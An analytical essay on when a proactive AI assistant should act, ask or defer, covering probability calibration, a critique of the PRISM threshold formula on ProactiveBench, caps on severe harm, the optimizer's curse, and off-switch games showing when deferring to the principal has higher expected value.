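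### A probability that is wrong

Now suppose the threshold is right but the assistant's probability q is not. If q is within ε of the correct probability p, the assistant can make a mistake only when p* lies between p and q. Then p is within ε of p*, so the loss is at most (b + c) · ε. For the ticket, an error of 0.05 in the probability leads to a loss of at most 2.5.

Systematic errors can be much larger than that. Let r(q) be the fraction of cases with score q in which the principal really has the goal. For a calibrated assistant, r(q) equals q. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss from miscalibration is (b + c) · |r(q) − p*| at every score where the miscalibration changes the decision. This is the formula for a wrong threshold with r(q) in place of p. If only 60% of the tickets an assistant rates at 0.90 are wanted, the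 expected gain calculated from its score is 5 per booking, but the actual result is an average loss of 10.

An operator can often correct this without changing the model. Suppose the score always rises with the true probability, and a score of 0.97 corresponds to a true probability of 0.80. The operator can move the cutoff to 0.97, or she can recalibrate by replacing each score with its true rate and keep the cutoff at 0.80. Both give the same decisions and require the same data on how often each score is right. Recalibration is more convenient if the assistant can also ask, because the same correction works for every cutoff. It also works if r(q) rises and then falls, when no single cutoff on the original score would.

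Neither repair helps if the score mixes cases that should be treated differently. Suppose an assistant gives a score of 0.85 to two equally common kinds of trip. The principal wants a ticket for every trip of one kind and for 70% of trips of the other. The score is perfectly calibrated, and booking earns 2.5 on average. An assistant that could tell the trips apart would book only the first kind and earn 5 on average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance in true probability among cases with the same score the grouping loss, and they prove upper and lower limits on the resulting loss in value. Here the variance is 0.0225, so the lower limit on the loss is 0.75, and the actual loss is 2.5.

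The same limitation arises when someone fits a model that is too simple. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prove that if a family of models contains the true probabilities, fitting it by maximum likelihood and then moving the threshold gives the best decisions however serious each kind of error is, provided there is enough data. If the family doesn't contain them, the best model depends on how serious each kind of error is. In their example, a straight line separates two overlapping clouds of points that are stretched in different directions. The best line when one kind of error is far more serious is perpendicular to the best line when the other kind is. Moving the threshold shifts a line without rotating it, so it can't turn one of these lines into the other.

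Switching from a threshold to expected value doesn't avoid this problem, because the expected-value rule uses the same posterior. It can be more sensitive to errors, since it also relies on the probabilities of rare harms. In the rent payment case, a severe mistake had a probability of 2%, and booking was worth −4.2. If the assistant underestimates that probability by 1.5 percentage points, putting it at 0.5%, and moves the difference to ordinary mistakes, it calculates a value of +2.7, which is 6.9 too high, and books.

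### How well calibrated are language models?

Most recent studies measure a model's confidence in its own answers. This is indirect evidence about an assistant, which must estimate the probability that a person wants something.

The accuracy of stated probabilities varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and computed Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. A score above 0.1875 doesn't by itself prove miscalibration, because a model that always said 50% and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated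 and score 0.25. But no calibrated model can score above 0.25 on average, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 suggests it was miscalibrated.

Newer models also differ in whether they overstate or understate their confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that, when guessing who wrote a text, Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, on questions that agents had to research, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

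For the ticket, 82% is still above the break-even probability, so GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence wouldn't matter there. If an unwanted ticket cost 60, the threshold would be 0.86, and acting at a true 82% would lose 2.6 on average. Raising the cutoff would help little, because almost all of the model's answers were in the top confidence band. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model always states its average accuracy. Such a model has no calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Small models' confidence is almost as uninformative, but they state much higher levels of it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether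 or not they are right.

Other scores are badly calibrated but still useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to state that chance. Its stated chances averaged 62% across the 87 valid problems, but it solved nine, or 10%. However, a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one 71% of the time.

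A different cutoff would make those scores useful for deciding which problems to attempt. Suppose a solution gains 8 and a failed attempt loses 1, so an attempt is worthwhile when its probability of success is above 1/9. Taking the scores literally would mean attempting every problem, for a total of 9 × 8 − 78 = −6. Attempting only the 26 problems with scores of at least 0.70 would solve six, for a total of 6 × 8 − 20 = +28. The best cutoff for other problems could easily be different, because these results include only nine successes. No cutoff would help at the ticket's stakes, because the success rate was below 40% even in the best band.

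Some scores don't rank cases correctly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when they were wrong. An operator could in principle reverse a score that is reliably backwards, but no adjustment would make an unrelated score useful for ranking.

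A calibration correction that works for one kind of task may also fail for another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy, but overconfidence grew as tasks got harder. A score of 0.90 then corresponds to lower accuracy on hard tasks than on easy ones, so a correction fitted to a mixture is wrong for both. Operators will often have to measure calibration themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed public reports on nine model families and argues that too few evaluations cover it.

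### ProactiveBench and PRISM

PRISM, the gate by Fu and colleagues, comes closest to directly testing these ideas on a proactive assistant. Its test set is ProactiveBench, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Proactive Agent* and built from recordings of people coding, writing and doing everyday tasks on their computers. For each of 233 events, such as a user switching to a code editor, the assistant proposes a task or stays silent. Lu and colleagues trained a model on human judgments to predict whether the user would accept.

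Three of the measures matter here:

- Recall is the number of accepted offers divided by the accepted offers plus the times the assistant stayed silent when help was needed.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of offers that the user rejects. It isn't the share of quiet moments that the assistant interrupts.
- F1 combines recall with precision, the share of offers that the user accepts, by taking their harmonic mean.

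Most of the models Lu and colleagues tested offered help far too often. GPT-4o had a recall of 98%, but 52% of its offers were false alarms. Their best system, a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, reached an F1 of 66.47, and 50% of its offers were false alarms.

In symbols, with n for the probability that the user needs help and a for the probability that she would accept an offer, PRISM makes the offer if a is at least

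C_FA / (C_FA + n · C_FN),

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed chance to help. If a is within 0.1 of this threshold, the system reasons about the case at greater length before deciding, which happens about 11% of the time. Fu and colleagues trained it by having a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, label events. They kept the 1,800 examples with the best combination of accepted offers and accurate probabilities, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them.

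| System | Judge | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' Qwen2-7B | models | 100% | 50.2% | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-8B without PRISM | models | 73.8% | 26.7% | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | models | 98.1% | 27.6% | 83.3 |
| PRISM | models | 98.9% | 22.9% | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | people | 99.1% | 29.7% | 82.1 |
| PRISM | people | 99.4% | 25.9% | 84.9 |

The main reported improvement, 20 points of F1 over Lu and colleagues' system, is probably inflated. Fu and colleagues replaced the original judge with a majority vote of three language models, but their figures for the older systems match those in the 2024 paper to the second decimal place, so those figures almost certainly come from the old judge. The gain of about 3 points over DeepSeek-R1 is more reliable, and human judges found nearly the same gain.

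A false-alarm rate of 23% is good only if the stakes are low. Offers are worth making on average if users accept more than c/(b + c) of them, where b is the benefit of an accepted offer and c is the loss from a rejected one. PRISM's 77% acceptance rate would be more than enough for a suggestion that a user can dismiss. If the assistant bought tickets with the same precision, it would lose about 1.5 per purchase.

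Both probabilities contributed. When Fu and colleagues fixed n, the probability of need, at 1 for every event, leaving only the probability of acceptance, false alarms more than doubled and F1 fell to 63.2. Using only the probability of need gave an F1 of 81.7.

They also recalibrated both probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. The constants were below 1, so this made the probabilities more extreme, which means the system had been underconfident. The average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points for need and from 13.2 to 7.4 for acceptance. The effect on decisions was modest, and its size is uncertain. F1 rose by 1.5 points in one table and 0.9 in another, and didn't change on coding events.

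When Fu and colleagues deliberately distorted the calibration, moderate distortions changed up to 18% of the decisions but left F1 between 82.8 and 85.7. Extreme distortions reduced F1 to 68.7 in one direction and 38.9 in the other. The squared loss would lead us to expect this pattern, since the decisions that flip after a small distortion are mostly those where the probability was already near the threshold.

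### Why did a cutoff of 0.5 win?

One of PRISM's own tests seems to count against deriving thresholds from costs. Fu and colleagues took Qwen3-8B before any fine-tuning or recalibration and compared three rules for when to offer help:

| Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0.5 | 92.4% | 72.0% | 80.7 |
| Cutoff computed once from the two costs | 38.5% | 59.7% | 46.8 |
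| Cutoff recomputed from the costs and n | 72.4% | 68.3% | 70.3 |

They blame miscalibration, arguing that the model's estimates of need were too noisy to use before training. But the rule that did worst doesn't use those estimates, so noise in them can't explain its result.

An algebra mistake is a more likely cause. In PRISM's derivation, offering help has an expected cost of (1 − a) · C_FA and staying silent has one of a · n · C_FN. The assistant should therefore make the offer when

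a/(1 − a) ≥ C_FA/(n · C_FN).

Appendix A inverts the right-hand side, giving n · C_FN/C_FA. Appendix B gives the software's default threshold as n · C_FN/(C_FA + n · C_FN), which is 1 minus the correct threshold. When C_FA = C_FN and the probability of need is 0.25, the inverted threshold is 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the assistant would need little confidence to interrupt someone who probably doesn't need help. According to a footnote, all the reported results use the inverted threshold.

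The results suggest that the footnote is too broad. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty for a false alarm from 0.25 to 1.2 times the penalty for a miss, recall fell from 100% to 89.6% and false alarms fell from 29.6% to 23.2%. This fits the correct threshold, which rises in that test and would reduce the number of offers, whereas the inverted threshold would fall and increase it. Fixing n at 1 lowers the correct threshold and raises the inverted one, and false alarms went up, as they should with the correct formula. Their conference slides also give the correct version.

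The comparison of the three rules fits only the inverted formula. Under the correct formula, the recomputed cutoff can never be lower than the cutoff computed once, because n is at most 1. Every offer made under the recomputed cutoff would then also be made under the cutoff computed once, so recomputing could not raise recall. But the reported recall is 72.4% with the recomputed cutoff and 38.5% with the cutoff computed once. Under the inverted formula, the recomputed cutoff is the lower of the two, which matches these results. This argument doesn't depend on what the costs were, as long as both rules used the same costs and the same estimates of acceptance.

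The paper doesn't give the weights for misses and false alarms in this comparison. In its test of the longer reasoning step, a miss counted twice as much as a false alarm. With those weights, the cutoff computed once should be 1/3, which would give at least as many offers as a cutoff of 0.5. The inverted formula gives 2/3, which would explain why recall dropped so sharply.

PRISM also reports a summary measure, the area under a curve of benefit against burden, whose values don't fit its definition. Appendix B defines burden as the share of events with an offer, and benefit as the same share with each offer weighted by its estimated probability of acceptance. Benefit therefore can't exceed burden, so the area can't exceed 0.5. Most of the reported areas are around 0.8, so some other formula must have produced them. The recall, precision and F1 figures don't depend on this area.

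The comparison still shows that the fixed cutoff of 0.5 had a better F1 than the two alternatives as Fu and colleagues ran them. If all three rules faced the same number of needs, the fixed cutoff also had the lowest total loss unless a false alarm was more than five times as bad as a miss. It accounts for over half of the F1 gap between the original Qwen3-8B and the finished PRISM, without any training.

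The untrained model's estimates of acceptance were also poor, and no higher cutoff could fix that. Raising the cutoff should first remove the offers users are least likely to accept, but here it lowered precision from 72% to 60%. On the same assumption about needs, users would have accepted about 84% of the offers that the higher cutoff removed and only 60% of those that remained.

But the comparison can't show that 0.5 beats a cutoff correctly derived from costs, because it probably never included that cutoff. The paper also doesn't show how a fixed cutoff of 0.5 would do after training, when the probabilities are better. A fair test would use the correct formula, state the costs, and score each rule by the total cost of its false alarms and misses. F1 is unsuitable because the cutoff that maximizes it doesn't depend on how harmful a false alarm is. F1 equals twice the number of accepted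 offers divided by the total number of offers and needs, so one more offer raises it whenever the probability of acceptance exceeds half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.80, the best cutoff is therefore about 0.40.

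## Can a threshold that departs from expected value be justified?

A threshold that departs from expected value lowers the expected value, as the assistant estimates it, whenever it changes the decision. Designers still have reasons to use one, because the principal may want a limit on severe harm or the right to decide some matters herself, and because the assistant's estimates may be wrong.

### Caps on severe harm

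Tang and colleagues have the assistant first rule out any action that the principal has not verifiably permitted, and any action whose probability of causing a loss above some severe level exceeds a cap. The assistant then picks the remaining action with the highest expected value.

Suppose it is late in the month and the meeting is important, so a wanted ticket is worth 30 instead of 10. As before, the principal wants the ticket with probability 0.90, an ordinary mistake costing 40 has a probability of 0.08, and a failed rent payment costing 500 has a probability of 0.02. Booking is worth

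0.90 × 30 − 0.08 × 40 − 0.02 × 500 = 27 − 3.2 − 10 = +13.8,

so the expected-value rule books. If the principal accepts at most a 1% chance of losing more than 300, the cap forbids the booking. The assistant can still ask her.

This cap is a threshold on the probability of severe harm, not on P(G). Early in the month, P(G) is also 0.90, but the rent payment can't fail, so the cap allows the booking. Raising t enough to stop the late booking would stop the early one too. Wanting to limit severe harm is therefore a reason to cap the probability of that harm, but it gives little reason to raise the threshold on P(G).

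A cap on each action's probability of harm doesn't limit the total risk, since 100 independent actions with a 1% chance of severe harm have a 63% chance of causing it at least once. In simulations for *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a guardrail blocked actions whose probability of harm exceeded a cap. Even when the guardrail used the true probabilities, the agent often died at a cap of 0.1, though almost never at much smaller caps.

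Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example if the principal would lose her job for missing the meeting. Tang and colleagues restrict their rule for intervening to cases where silence passes both tests, so a designer has to decide separately what the assistant should do when silence fails either one.

### Could a very large cost replace the cap?

Raising the cost of a failed rent payment above 500 to reflect how bad it is would not have the same effect as the cap. Apart from the risk of a failed payment, the late booking is worth 23.8, so any cost above 1,190 would stop it when that risk is 2%. But if a wanted ticket were worth 300, the booking would be worth 266.8 apart from that risk, and stopping it would take a cost above 13,340. With a cost that high, the assistant would refuse the original booking even at a 0.5% risk of a failed payment, which the cap allows.

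No other finite penalty solves this problem, because the expected-value rule depends on how much the booking would gain and the cap doesn't. The assistant's posterior can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty of a wanted ticket, an ordinary mistake and a severe mistake. For any fixed payoffs, the expected-value choice between booking and doing nothing switches along one straight line. The cap adds a second line, which gives the region where the assistant may book a corner inside the triangle that no payoffs for two actions can produce.

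An infinite cost would be too strict, because any chance of a failed payment would rule out booking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for priorities that no finite benefit can offset. If the assistant ranked actions first by their probability of severe harm and then by their other payoffs, doing nothing would beat a very useful booking with a one-in-a-million risk. The cap allows any action with a risk below 1%, and the assistant then chooses among the allowed actions by expected value.

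Tang and colleagues' model sets a budget over time for interruptions, privacy losses and questions, then converts each budget into a penalty per unit. They keep permission and severe harm out of this conversion so that a large enough benefit can't justify an exception.

### When the payoff estimates are unreliable

Only the average payoff matters, so uncertainty about a payoff is not by itself a reason to raise the threshold. The problem arises when the assistant uses noisy estimates to choose an action.

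*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are each worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 30 options, it will average about 2 (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

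The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the average overestimate at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. Their original paper had given 0.22 and 0.05.

An assistant that thinks of 30 possible favours and picks the best-looking one will therefore tend to overrate it, and may act when it should do nothing. Requiring a higher estimate before acting doesn't remove this bias. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) finds the same overvaluation whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that in online experiments the bias grows with both the noise and the selection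 threshold. A stricter threshold may select actions that are better on average but whose value is more overestimated.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls extreme estimates back towards what is typical. This is called shrinkage. Suppose the actions an assistant considers have a true advantage that averages −10, with a standard deviation of 20, and the errors are again normal. If an estimate e has an error with standard deviation σ, the shrunken estimate is

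w · e − (1 − w) · 10, where w = 400/(400 + σ²).

The assistant should act if this is positive:

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate, w | Act if the estimate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 40 |

A fixed margin of 10 matches shrinkage exactly if every error has a standard deviation of 20. If reliability varies, the margin is too strict for the more reliable estimates and too lax for the less reliable ones. A fixed margin also implicitly assumes a particular average value for actions. If that average were 0, the right margin would be 0 in every row, and shrinkage would matter only for choosing between actions. Raising the threshold t on P(G) is an even cruder correction, because an assistant can be certain of the goal and still badly overestimate the benefit of acting.

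Shrinkage is difficult because someone has to supply the prior. Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to this choice, arguably even more so after selection. Their method varies the amount of shrinkage from case to case. Under the formulas in a later version, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), if the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 20, ordinary shrinkage towards zero reduces an estimate of 400 to 200, while the newer method reduces it only to 396. For a ticket that might save the principal's job, the right answer depends on whether benefits of 400 really occur or estimates that large usually come from errors.

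A simple threshold is easier to defend when nobody knows enough to choose a prior. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) finds that accepting the first good-enough option is typically worse than optimizing when the risks are known, but it treats uncertainty as a separate case. Even under uncertainty, a designer who picks the threshold t that did best in a trial has selected the highest of several noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to t as well. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this bias to overfitting. The remedy is to measure the chosen threshold's performance on fresh data, as Probabl did for its card-fraud threshold.

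### Thresholds as promises

For Horvitz, a principal who sets a threshold of 0.95 directly still implies a ratio of harm to benefit of 19 to 1. But she may have no such ratio in mind, and may only want to make the decision herself whenever the assistant is less than 95% sure.

The two readings lead to different behaviour when the facts change. Suppose the railway makes every fare refundable. If she chose 0.95 from her estimate of the payoffs, the assistant should lower the threshold straight away. If she meant it as a limit on the assistant's authority, the assistant should keep to it and tell her about the new fares.

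*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes that kind of authority as a mandate, a revocable authorization that determines what an agent may do for its principal. Tang and colleagues' model has a similar record of permissions, which lists the actions, objects and purposes the user has authorized and when each permission expires. Only verified consent can extend it, so the assistant can't infer an extension from her accepting its last three bookings.

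A defender of expected value can reply that keeping a promise has value too. Suppose the user will hand over her card only if the assistant promises never to book at a posterior below 0.95. If posteriors are evenly spread, this threshold earns an average of 0.44 per decision. A threshold of 0.80 would earn 1.00 with the card, but it earns nothing because she wouldn't hand the card over. The promise is the better policy, even though keeping it means giving up an expected gain of 5 at a posterior of 0.90. An assistant that counted only the current booking's payoffs would break the promise. The user may also value control for its own sake, as some users of the robot arm seemed to.

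This defence works only if she can check that the assistant keeps its promise. Tang and colleagues recommend that the log record the evidence, the important uncertainties and the permission checks behind each action, instead of an explanation written afterwards. A log of probabilities above 0.95 shows that the assistant followed the rule, but to learn whether she wanted at least 95% of the tickets, she has to count the ones she wanted.

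### When deferring has the higher expected value

Sometimes expected value alone is enough reason why the assistant should leave the decision to the principal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both want what is best for the human, but the robot is unsure what that is.

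At a posterior of 0.90, booking the usual ticket at once is worth 9 − 4 = +5. Waiting is worth 0.90 × 10 = +9 if the principal allows only wanted bookings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the principal always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. This holds at 0.999 as well as at 0.90. Under that assumption, a rule never to book without approval agrees with maximizing expected value.

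The result assumes that waiting has no cost. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds costs for asking and for stepping in. In its simplest case, the assistant should subtract the cost of stepping in from the harm, multiply the difference by the probability that the action is harmful, and ask only if the product exceeds the cost of asking. For the ticket, if stepping in costs 2, asking is worthwhile when it costs less than 0.10 × (40 − 2) = 3.8.

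People also make mistakes. For a robot whose belief about the action's value is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, as a function of the action's value, and π′ is the slope of that function. The average slope, E[π′], measures how strongly her decisions respond to the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and she responds well to the stakes. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

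Suppose the principal answers correctly 90% of the time, whether or not she wants the ticket. Then waiting is better than booking only if the posterior probability that she wants it is below 36/37, or about 0.973. At a probability of 0.99, booking is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 8.87.

The assistant may also know something the principal doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a program for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which one the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

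| | Program for old system | Program for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best response is to allow the program only on the new system, for an average of 1. If it runs programs for the old system without asking and waits with the others, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell her which program it has, she could allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. But partial communication sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

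Overconfidence gives a stronger reason for a fixed rule. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building task, a robot that reads the person's moves literally and starts more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape will complete that shape whichever move she makes, so her moves alone can't correct the robot. But making a robot artificially doubtful is a poor solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from.

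Requiring approval doesn't change the assistant's probabilities. With a principal who is right 90% of the time, asking is worth 0.63 less than booking when the true probability is 0.99. But if the assistant reports 0.99 when the true probability is 0.85, booking is worth 2.5 and asking 7.05, so asking gains 4.55. Always asking is therefore better if more than about 12% of the cases the assistant rates at 0.99 have a true probability of 0.85 and the rest are rated correctly. An assistant that knew it made these errors would lower its probability below 0.973, the point at which asking becomes better, and would ask without being required to. If it doesn't know, an operator with a record of past bookings can see the errors and require approval. Asking then has the higher expected value given the operator's evidence, but not given the assistant's.
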